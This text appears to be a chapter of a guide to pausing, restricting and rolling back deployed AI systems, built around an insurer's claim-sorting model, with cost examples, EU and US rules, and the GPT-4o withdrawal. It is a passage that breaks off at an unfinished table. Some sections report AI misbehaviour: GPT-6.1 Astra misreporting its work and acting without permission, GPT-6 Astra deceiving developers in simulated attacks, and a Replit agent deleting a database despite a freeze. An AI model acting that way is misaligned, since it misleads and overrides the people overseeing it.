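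Every pause or restriction also needs an end date. The oil and gas company in Drupsteen and Hasle's study found that its quick fixes tended to become permanent, and a restriction can too if nobody has to renew it. The organisation has to decide what happens if everyone forgets the date. If the restriction lapses by default, users regain the service, but the fault may remain. For a fault that can injure someone, the restriction should stay until a named person approves lifting it.

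### What a stop costs, and who pays for the fault

Some invented figures show how to choose between these actions. A system makes 10,000 decisions a day. A report arrives, and whoever triages it estimates a 20% chance that 2% of the decisions are wrong, at a cost of €300 each. If the fault is real, it does this much harm a day:

10,000 × 0.02 × €300 = €60,000

There is a 20% chance that the suspected errors are real, which makes the expected harm €12,000 a day. A full pause would cost €30,000 a day in lost service and overtime. The suspected errors all fall into one category of decision, and restricting only that category would cost €3,000.

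| Action | Daily cost of the action | Expected harm that continues | Total cost to everyone | Total cost to a deployer that bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | €0 | €12,000 | €12,000 | €1,200 |
| Restrict the category | €3,000 | €0 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Pause everything | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €30,000 |

Restriction is clearly the best choice for everyone taken together. It is worth its cost even if the chance of a real fault is only 5%, because 5% of €60,000 is €3,000. A full pause is worth its cost only if that chance is at least 50%.

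Deployers often fail to act because they bear only part of the harm, as in the last column. A deployer that bears a tenth of it expects to lose €1,200 a day by carrying on, so it has no financial reason to spend €3,000 on a restriction. Restricting the category would be worthwhile only if the deployer were at least 50% sure of the fault. A full pause would never be worthwhile, because even a certain fault would cost the deployer only €6,000 a day. An insurer may have even less incentive to act, since it keeps the money while a claim waits.

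One answer is to make the deployer bear more of the harm, through compensation or fines. In the example, the deployer's share of the harm would have to rise from a tenth to a quarter before restricting the system was in its interest at a 20% chance. The organisation can also give the power to stop the system to someone whose budget would not suffer as a result.

This assumes that someone knows which category to restrict. Otherwise the only choices are to pause the system, which costs €30,000 a day, or to carry on, which is cheaper at €12,000. Finding out which decisions are affected is therefore worth €9,000 a day, which is a strong reason to keep records that let engineers compare one group of sessions with another.

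Money is also a poor measure of some harms, and few people would want to wait for this calculation before switching off a system that might be endangering patients.

### Limits agreed in advance

It is easier to agree on a trigger, such as the insurer's limit of twenty misplaced claims a week, before the count has reached it. In March, with the extension to car claims about to start, it would seem reasonable to put off acting on twenty-one misplaced claims.

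The limit has to be high enough that the count seldom exceeds it by chance. Suppose the clerk normally finds 12 such claims a week, and the weekly count varies as independent random events do (a Poisson distribution). The count will then exceed twenty in about 1.2% of ordinary weeks, so there is roughly a 17% chance of at least one false alarm in sixteen weeks. If the true rate doubles to 24, there is a 76% chance that the count will exceed twenty in the first week, and a 94% chance that it will do so within two weeks. A limit of fifteen would detect the doubling sooner but would also be exceeded in many ordinary weeks.

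Hospitals have tested triggers of this kind on a large scale, though not for AI. In the MERIT trial, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005, 12 of 23 Australian hospitals, chosen at random, introduced an emergency team that staff could call as soon as a patient met written criteria, such as a dangerously fast pulse. Staff in these hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But they called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

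So people may not act on a written trigger even when they have the right to do so and a patient's life may depend on it. Software can avoid some of this hesitation by restricting a function automatically when a count passes the limit. This works only for faults the software counts, and the insurer's monitoring software had never detected a problem with the letters.

A trigger also needs a rule for when the decision-maker does not answer. In most organisations the system then keeps running, although nobody chose that rule. In the example above, each day of waiting for permission to restrict the system has an expected net cost of €9,000, so if a manager is unreachable over a three-day weekend, the expected cost is €27,000. A better rule is that if the owner has not answered within, say, two hours, the right to decide passes to the deputy, and after another two hours to whoever is on duty. That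 person may restrict or pause the system but not withdraw it, and must tell the owner at once.

For a large public service, a few hours may be too long to wait for someone with the authority to act. OpenAI made its first correction to the flattering version of GPT-4o late on a Sunday night, which a company can do only if such a person is reachable at that hour. A deployer should also be able to stop using a system without the developer's consent, since the developer may be in another time zone or out of business.

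### Front-line workers who may stop the work

Car makers have given this power to people on the factory floor for decades. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who finds a defect or falls behind pulls the *andon* cord, which lights a signal and brings a team leader to help. The line keeps moving while they work on the problem and stops only if they haven't solved it by the time the car reaches a fixed point. Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard case study *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992) reports that the average worker at the company's Kentucky plant pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

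The cord is therefore mainly a quick way to get help, and the line stops only if that help isn't enough. When Toyota and General Motors opened a joint plant in California in 1984, staffed largely by workers from a closed GM factory, GM's managers were surprised that Toyota meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. In *How to Change a Culture* (2010), John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the venture, recalls Toyota replying that it meant to give them an obligation to stop it. The plant soon made much better cars, but Toyota had also changed the training, the supervision and many other things, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord.

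In oil, mining and construction, many companies have *stop-work authority*, under which anyone on site may halt a job that looks dangerous. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in April 2010, when the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and eleven people died. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US commission that investigated the disaster, describes a survey of the crew a few weeks before the explosion, in which about 46% of respondents felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

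Fear was one obstacle to using the right to stop dangerous work, and another was the crew's belief that the work was safe. On the last evening, they tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings indicated that it was not, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and carried on.

Even a worker who recognises the danger and does not fear punishment has reasons to hesitate before stopping work. David Weber and colleagues gave their 2018 study of stop-work decisions a title that expresses the workers' view: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." The delay is certain, visible and attributed to the worker, while nobody can point to an accident that did not happen. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, add that crews who meet a hazard more often change how they do the job than face a plain choice between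 stopping and continuing. This is often sensible, but it can hide the hazard from managers, who see the job finished on time.

The insurer's clerk is in a similar position. If the clerk takes letters away from the model, they will pile up visibly by lunchtime, and it would be easier to pull out the worst cases by hand and say nothing. A manager can make the power easier to use by coming quickly when the clerk uses it, as Toyota's team leaders do, and by not asking the clerk to justify the pile. If a system is known to make mistakes and nobody has restricted it in a year, the manager should ask why.

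Since 2013, American offshore rules have required operators to let anyone on a facility stop work when danger is imminent, without fear of reprisal. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that there is no danger or that it has passed. Restarting an AI system may require approval from more than one person, because the deployer usually cannot inspect the model.

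### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed powers to stop an AI system, but only for *high-risk* systems. These are systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14*, *Article 20* and *Article 26* pages.

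Under Article 14, which concerns design, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to stop it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The safe state matters because a machine that stops halfway through a movement may be more dangerous than one that finishes. These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the system.

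The deployer's duties are in Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. It does not have to wait for the developer to agree. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. (In the Act, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches systems that customers already have.)

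These articles do not answer the insurer's pencilled question. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority but lets the deployer decide how to organise oversight, so it does not specify who may suspend the system, for how long, or who may restart it. If the developer cannot be reached after a serious incident, the article transfers the duty to notify the authorities to the deployer.

None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, moved the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already on the market before its date is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The law firm Cooley attributes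 the delay mainly to the technical standards not being ready.

Some outside powers already apply. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, in force since August 2, 2026, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. Fifteen working days is three weeks, in which the fault in the cost example would cause €252,000 of expected harm. The requirements for high-risk systems do not bind anyone until December 2027, so an order before then would probably have to rest on the Act's bans or its transparency rules.

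The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's *Article 93* page shows that it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. According to Cooley, the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and alone supervises most products whose maker also built the underlying model. If such a company ignores an order to correct its product, the European Union's 2026 regulation lets the AI Office charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. This charge raises the cost of delay, which was low for the deployer in the cost example.

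On December 2, 2026, the same regulation banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer whose system was not meant for this can still be in breach if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". For this one kind of harm, ignoring reports can therefore make it illegal to offer the system.

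The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework asks organisations to have mechanisms for overriding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It also asks them to make sure that people understand who is responsible for using those mechanisms, which many company policies fail to do. But the framework is voluntary, and "intended use" is a weak test when a system's purpose is the problem, as with Robodebt, whose averaging produced the debts that its designers intended.

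Federal agencies have a stricter rule, which requires them to safely stop using any "high-impact" AI that does not comply with a set of minimum practices. The rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices, which include testing before deployment and an impact assessment. The law firm Hunton also lists safeguards for human intervention and appeals for the people affected. Agencies also need a plan to discontinue a high-impact system when it performs badly.

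Each agency's chief AI officer can issue a written waiver of these practices for a particular system if following them would raise the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must renew each waiver every year and can revoke it at any time. The agency must publish a summary with the reasons, which gives outsiders a record of inaction that is usually missing. One weakness is that Vought also makes the officer who decides on waivers responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency.

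| Rule | Who can be made to stop or correct a system | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14, 20 and 26 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Not yet applicable; first date December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Companies whose risky system breaches the Act | Applicable since August 2, 2026, with few breaches to enforce so far |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Developers of general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
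| AI Act, ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | Developers and deployers | Applicable since December 2, 2026 |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Voluntary |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | Deadline for the minimum practices passed on April 3, 2026 |

Almost none of this would apply to the insurer even if it were in the EU, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not sorting household claims. For now, the insurer's power to stop the system depends entirely on the form.

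### A model stopped before release

A system is easiest to stop before anyone depends on it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 Astra had become less inclined to give up on tasks. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account of two ways it had got worse. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and stopping it from becoming lazy.

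OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block launches over faults such as deception, and it did so with Astra 6.1 despite some downsides. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came the day before the company's developer conference, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But the model had scored badly on alignment tests, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would also act on testers' unease if no test score supported it. Neither Pearl nor Jackson reports who made the decision or how far the model fell below the required standard.

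A company that withdraws a model after release has more people to answer to. Customers have built products on it and adjusted their prompts to suit its behavior, and some users have grown attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A late withdrawal also suggests that the release was a mistake, which people harmed by the model may use as evidence in lawsuits. And if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

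OpenAI's decision applied only to the unreleased model. On the same day, Jackson notes, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, it had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by using fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two models were given different tests, so these accounts cannot show which was more dangerous. They do illustrate how a developer might delay a launch because of a fault, but try to manage such a fault if customers already have the product.

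A company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release. Jackson blames OpenAI for repeatedly failing to secure its internal models, whose agents had targeted outside organisations. Jackson also reports that the company will build future versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jackson mainly argues that a private company should not be making this decision at all. OpenAI's competitors may be less cautious, and every developer has a financial reason to release. But the developer runs most of the tests and knows the model best, so an outside body would need early access and its own experts. That body could still have its own power to stop a release, alongside the company's. If either could block a release over the other's objection, a mistake by one would be less likely to reach the public.

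### False alarms and lost services

Making a system easy to stop will produce false alarms. In the cost example, where each report had a 20% chance of being right, four out of five restrictions would respond to a fault that did not exist. Five one-day restrictions would cost €15,000 and prevent, on average, €60,000 of harm from the one real fault. Five full pauses would cost €150,000 and prevent the same harm. At least with numbers like these, false alarms are a good reason to avoid easy pauses but not easy restrictions.

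The cost of stopping a system must also include the mistakes of whatever replaces it. If people took over all 10,000 decisions and got 1% of them wrong, at €300 each, the errors would cost €30,000 a day. That is half the harm from the suspected fault if the fault is real, and if it is not, the stop prevents no harm at all. Some replacements are worse. A hospital that switches off software for spotting infections may have too few nurses to watch for them as closely, and a tenant who relied on a city's translation tool may not apply for help.

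These losses are easy to overlook. People harmed by an AI system's error may complain about it, but those who lose a useful service often do not know that someone switched it off, or have nowhere to report the loss. Whoever orders a stop should therefore record who will lose the service and what they will use instead, and the daily review should check whether the substitute is working.

False alarms do further damage if people learn to ignore alarms. About eleven in twelve pulls of Toyota's cord do not stop the line, but the company can tolerate them because each takes only a moment of a team leader's time. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a brief hold that sends suspect cases to a person for review for an hour or two. If most holds of one kind prove unnecessary, the owner can raise the threshold for that kind without taking away the staff's power to call holds.

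If a system is easy to stop, people could also shut it down by flooding the organisation with complaints. Counting confirmed cases instead of complaints removes most of this danger. The insurer's limit already works this way, because the clerk counts claims in the queue.

The finance director eventually answers the question in pencil. The head of claims may stop the model from sorting letters without anyone else's approval, and the clerk may do so if neither the head of claims nor the deputy replies by four o'clock on a Friday. Letting the model sort letters again will require approval from the head of claims and a manager from another department, after the clerk has checked a sample. The IT department files the amended form and then points out that the software has only one switch, which turns off sorting for every claim, including those sent by web form.

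## What it takes to roll an AI system back

The head of claims now has the right to stop the model from sorting letters, but the software can only turn the model off for all claims, which staff would then have to sort by hand. Suppose the model sorts 3,000 claims a week, 150 of them letters, and a person needs four minutes for each. Sorting only the letters by hand would take ten hours a week, but sorting all the claims would take 200, the work of more than five full-time clerks. The insurer moved the clerks who did this work to other jobs when the model arrived, so on the first Friday over the limit, the head of claims will probably leave the model running.

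The right to order a rollback is useless if nobody has kept the earlier version in working order. Most of the work that makes a rollback possible has to happen before anyone reports a fault.

### What makes up a version

A model's name identifies only part of what produces an answer.

| Part | What it does | A change that could alter the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | The supplier puts a new model behind the old name |
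| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Somebody adds a line asking for shorter answers |
| Retrieval data | Supplies documents that the system looks up before answering | A department uploads next year's policy wording |
| Tools | Let the system use other programs | A postcode service returns its results in a new format |
| Routing | Chooses the model or server for each request | Short questions start going to a cheaper model |
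| Sampling code and settings | Choose each next word and limit how long the model thinks | An engineer updates the software on the chips |

An organisation has to record these parts together, because a part that works in one combination can fail in another. If each of the six parts has had three versions, there are 729 possible combinations. If the changes came one at a time, the insurer has run only thirteen of them. Restoring last month's weights while keeping this month's prompt may create a fourteenth, which nobody has tested. It is safer to give each combination a single label and log that label with every answer.

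When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a fault in one component looked like a fault in the whole system. Chief executive Sam Altman said the next day that the "autoswitcher", which chose the model for each query, had broken for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Replacing the model's weights would not have fixed the autoswitcher.

Suppliers can also change a part without telling anyone. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, cites measurements showing that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023 after updates made without notice. A deployer can partly protect itself by using a *snapshot*, a fixed version with a date in its name, if the supplier offers one. OpenAI let other companies' software use the current ChatGPT version of GPT-4o under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". The newest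 dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that OpenAI never published one for the later versions. When OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, customers who had built on it could not go back to the version they had been using.

The deployer should keep its own copy of every part of the system it can. In its list of retirements, OpenAI gave November 30, 2026 as the closing date for its store of reusable prompts and its hosted testing tools, and it told customers to move the prompts into their own code. A company that missed the notice could have lost both its old prompt and the tests for comparing it with the new one on the same day.

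### Going back

Suppose that in June, storm-damage claims start landing in the insurer's slow queue, and the engineer on duty decides to roll back. The engineer first has to find out what changed. A working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, so Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, advises starting with whatever touched the system last. That requires a log of new versions and settings at every layer. The supplier's changes may not appear in the insurer's log, however, and Iyer recommends detecting changes instead of relying on a record of them. The insurer could run the same fifty old claims through the model every night and check whether any switch queues.

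The engineer then has to confirm that the earlier version still runs. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, an account of practice at Google, Hilton (2017) advises any team that has not rolled back for a few weeks to do it "just because", while nothing is wrong. According to an article that O'Reilly published with Google, far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and find out during an outage that they are not.

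A changed database is a common reason a system can't be rolled back. For example, a new version might add a queue for urgent claims, and the old software can't process claims marked urgent. Hilton's solution is to release the change in two stages. The first release behaves like the old version but can also read urgent claims. The team then changes the database and releases a second version that uses the new queue. If the second version fails, the team can return to the first without touching the database.

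Next, the engineer sends a small share of claims, say 5%, to the old version and compares the two versions' results over the same hours. This trial should be short, because the other 95% of claims are still going through the faulty version. The trial can show that the old version starts, finds its documents and puts claims into queues that exist, but it will usually be too small to prove that the fault has gone. If nothing breaks, the engineer switches the remaining claims to the old version and keeps the faulty version's logs and settings for later study.

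Finally, someone has to tell the clerks when the change happened and which claims the faulty version sorted, since those claims are still in the wrong queue. People who had got used to the new version also need a warning, because some may rely on the urgent queue, which the rollback removed.

### Releasing a change to a few users first

A rollback is much easier if most users never received the change. In a *canary release*, named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas, engineers give a new version to a small part of the traffic for a limited time and compare it with the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* works through a version that fails on 20% of requests. If it goes to everybody, one request in five fails. If it goes to 5% of the traffic, the failure rate across the whole service is

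0.05 × 20% = 1%

When a canary release sends 1% of traffic to a new version, a fault in that version is hard to see in the overall error figures, so Google breaks errors down by version. It warns against before-and-after comparisons and suggests using perhaps a dozen measures at most. Engineers who get too many false alarms from a canary start to ignore it.

These examples concern software whose failures show up as errors. A language model returns bad advice as promptly as good advice, and the error count doesn't rise. Anthropic's releases to small groups did not reveal the faults that its users later reported. Complaints can reveal such faults, but slowly. In the earlier example, where a fault raised the complaint rate from 1% to 5%, engineers needed a few hundred affected sessions to be reasonably sure of it. A deployer that sends 5% of its 2,000 weekly sessions to the canary collects only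 100 a week, so it would need more than two weeks. A small deployer may do better to have people read fifty of the canary's answers.

A *feature switch* lets staff turn off one function without installing a different version of the system. The insurer lacks one. Its supplier would have to add a setting that the software checks before sorting each claim, so that anything marked as a letter goes to a person when the setting is off. The code is short, but someone has to think of separating letters from other claims beforehand, and test that letters removed from the model's queue reach a person.

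*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) recommends identifying a "big red button" before every risky change. The button is one simple action that undoes the change. The paper describes how an engineer at Google narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

### Restore first, investigate afterwards

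Google's troubleshooting guidance tells engineers who receive a report of a serious fault to get the service working as well as possible before looking for the cause, even though their instinct will be to look for the cause first. They should save the evidence as they do so. The guidance compares them to pilots, who learn to keep flying the aeroplane before they work out what is wrong with it. Google's policy for new releases, according to Hilton, is to roll back when a team finds or reasonably suspects an error, and to investigate afterwards. Nobody treats a request to roll back as an attack on whoever wrote the code.

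Hilton says that releasing a quick fix instead of rolling back has gone wrong many times at Google, because people make mistakes when they write code with a manager standing over them, and the rushed version has had less testing than the one it replaces.

The rule saves money because people can roll a system back without understanding the fault. In the earlier cost example, a real fault did €60,000 of harm a day, which adds up to €420,000 if finding the cause takes a week. If a rollback takes an hour and works, the harm is €2,500. Even if there is only a one-in-four chance that the latest change caused the fault, trying the rollback first saves more than €100,000 on average, minus whatever the new version's improvements were worth.

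This is advice from one company about ordinary software, and none of these guides compares teams that follow the rule with teams that don't. The advice also assumes that the earlier version was good. If the June update had closed a security hole, going back would reopen it. Walcer and colleagues add that the risk of a countermeasure should match the severity of the fault. They draw this lesson from a fifteen-minute YouTube failure in 2016, when an emergency step to reduce the load set off further failures. The rule also can't fix the problem the clerk originally reported, because the model has misplaced scanned letters since the insurer installed it. People sorted the letters before then, so there is no earlier model to restore.

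### When there is nothing to go back to

A deployer that rents its model can lose the old version when the supplier switches it off. OpenAI will retire the original GPT-5 from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, on December 11, 2026, and recommends gpt-6.1-sol as the replacement. A deployer that switches on December 10 can go back for only one day, while one that switches in October has two months to discover any work the new model handles badly. Moving early has little downside and leaves time for a rollback, but many customers wait. In February 2026 a user of Microsoft's cloud service asked whether a retirement applied there too, because "I need to switch it before my prod goes down" (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*).

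OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. In practice the notice can be shorter. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, three months later, and its retirement list does not explain the difference. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data become unavailable when the underlying model is retired. Some customers may be able to keep a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity, so it is worth asking about this before signing a contract.

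When a developer publishes a model's weights, a deployer with its own copy can return to it at any time, but the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous version. It can only publish a corrected version and a warning, and hope that people install the correction. Some users would accept that risk. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a campaigner's October 2026 proposal that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, so that users could run the model without OpenAI serving it. If OpenAI agreed, it could not correct faults in the copies users had downloaded.

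A third difficulty arises when nobody can do the work by hand. The insurer may have moved its clerks, and training new ones would take a few months, but it would need them most in the first week. It could keep a small reserve by having two people sort a sample of claims by hand every month, as Hilton's teams practise their rollbacks. This would also show how many claims a person gets wrong, which the insurer needs to know to decide whether to stop the model at all. Services can also prepare a reduced mode. If the model had to be stopped, two clerks could sort only the claims that mention water or injury and leave the rest for later.

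### Actions that others have built on

After a rollback, the next answer comes from a better version of the system. But a rollback does not undo what an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, has already done. In one of Iyer's examples, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 although its user had ordered a freeze on changes. Restoring an earlier version of the agent would not bring back the data.

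The problem grows when another team has already acted on the model's outputs, which Iyer calls *rollback asymmetry*. One team's faulty model produces outputs that a second team's system uses to change records, send letters and make decisions. When the first team rolls back its model, its own dashboards look normal again, but the second team still has the altered records and no one is responsible for finding them. Robodebt had this problem, since ending the averaging did not by itself cancel the debts already raised.

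Iyer argues that the authority to roll back must therefore include *reconciliation*, or correcting the downstream effects. The two teams should jointly name an owner for the connection between them who can order changes on both sides. Otherwise the first team can fix its model and close the report, while the second discovers the damage months later.

Reconciling what an AI system has already done depends on records. Suppose an agent at the insurer books repair firms, 400 bookings a day, and a fault makes 2% of them wrong. After three days, 24 of the 1,200 bookings are wrong, and somebody has to check them all unless the log can narrow the search. Some of the 24 firms will not have started, so the insurer can cancel. Others will have bought materials or turned down other jobs, and cancelling would only move the loss to them. An hour's delay before each booking becomes final would let the insurer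 stop the most recent ones with almost no loss, although an hour matters when a pipe has burst.

The evidence for Iyer's argument is thin. The paper describes three hypothetical kinds of team, from ordinary software teams to "AI-native" ones, and scores how well each could detect, contain and escalate fifteen possible failures. Each ability gets 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 6 per failure. The AI-native team scores 2 or less on five failures, while the other teams never score that low. Giving the AI-native team named owners for three neglected areas, including the connection to other teams, removes all five low scores.

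But Iyer builds the model on the assumption that AI-native teams lack those owners, so the result nearly restates the assumption. Iyer admits that the main finding depends on it, and shows that the finding holds under most random changes to the other assumptions. Iyer supports the assumption with a table of public incidents and a panel of three senior engineering managers, who marked an item as recognisable in 90 of their 94 ratings. Iyer did not observe any team recovering from a fault. The case for reconciliation is convincing mainly because of the simple fact that restoring one system cannot change what another has already done.

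### A framework from 2023, and what followed

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out an early plan for correcting the most capable models after release. The plan is meant for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons, but most of it suits smaller faults too. It lists five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone uses the model, removing a capability, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. In one hypothetical scenario, a company discovers that criminals are running large numbers of agents on its model, and lowers the hourly request limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

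The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation is the most useful stage for deployers because it includes agreeing on fallbacks with customers who would suffer if the model stopped. A fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and the contract should require one. The plan covers only models whose developer controls access to them.

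It is hard to show that anyone has adopted the 2023 plan directly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same corrections and reprints the plan's diagram, but it calls the 2023 work "our report", so it is not independent support. Some of the plan's ideas have since appeared in rules and company policies, though they may have come from elsewhere. The EU can now ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods for safety reasons, which resembles the plan's advice to have customers accept corrections as part of the deal. OpenAI also names a replacement for each retiring model, but its retirement policy includes no fallback for customers who lose a model suddenly.

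O'Brien and colleagues also predicted that withdrawing AI systems would get harder with time. Few people had come to depend on Microsoft's chatbot Tay when the company pulled it after 16 hours because of its toxic output, or on Galactica, a scientific-text model that made things up, when Meta pulled it after three days.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu, when OpenAI first removed it on August 7, 2025. GPT-5 replaced it and several other models with no transition period. Old conversations opened in the new model, according to the release announcement cited by Willison (2025). Users protested immediately, and the next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that by August 12 it was available by default to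 all paying users, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also called the abrupt removal "a mistake", according to the newsletter item *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*.

In this case, users complained about the withdrawal of a model, and OpenAI reversed it. The company could restore the model within days because it still had a working version, and the people who wanted it back were paying customers with a simple request. Some had practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts from the protest, quotes a user who called the loss without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a companion.

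Wu later collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. Of all posts clear enough to classify, only 2% were mainly about alternatives. Searching for the campaign's hashtag finds its supporters, so these figures don't measure what most users wanted.

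User protests also cannot show that keeping GPT-4o was good for the people who asked for it. OpenAI had withdrawn the model's April update for flattery, and said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. Someone who relies on a model in that way may be among the first to protest when it is removed. But a user who had built a year's work around GPT-4o suffered a real loss, and removing it abruptly treated both kinds of user poorly.

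OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users only fifteen days' notice. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was, because 0.1% of every hundred million users is 100,000 people, and if OpenAI counted free accounts, the total included many people who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Since September 2025, ChatGPT had also been able to move sensitive conversations to another model partway through, whatever model the user had selected.

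By Wu's count of posts, the protests were larger in February than in August, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that users were also unhappy in November about losing GPT-5.6, a later model, and thought its replacement was worse.

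The insurer is a single customer and cannot produce a protest on that scale. It asks its supplier for a switch that would let letters go to a person while the model sorts everything else. The IT department sends the request to the supplier's help desk, with the clerk's six examples attached, and gets a ticket number. Two weeks later, the clerk counts twenty-three misplaced claims, and the ticket's status changes from "new" to "under review".

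## Escalation when the first recipient does not act

The status "under review" does not show the insurer who is reviewing the request for a switch or when they will finish. The supplier's help desk can record the request but cannot order an engineer to build the switch. Unless someone has the duty to pass the request on, it could stay at the help desk for months while the clerk continues to count misplaced claims every Friday.

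An *escalation path* is the set route by which an unresolved report reaches someone with more power to act. It needs severity levels, a time limit at each stage, a named next recipient and a duty to answer in writing. The insurer and its supplier could agree on this one:

| Severity | Example | Time limit at each stage | First recipient | Next recipient | Last recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
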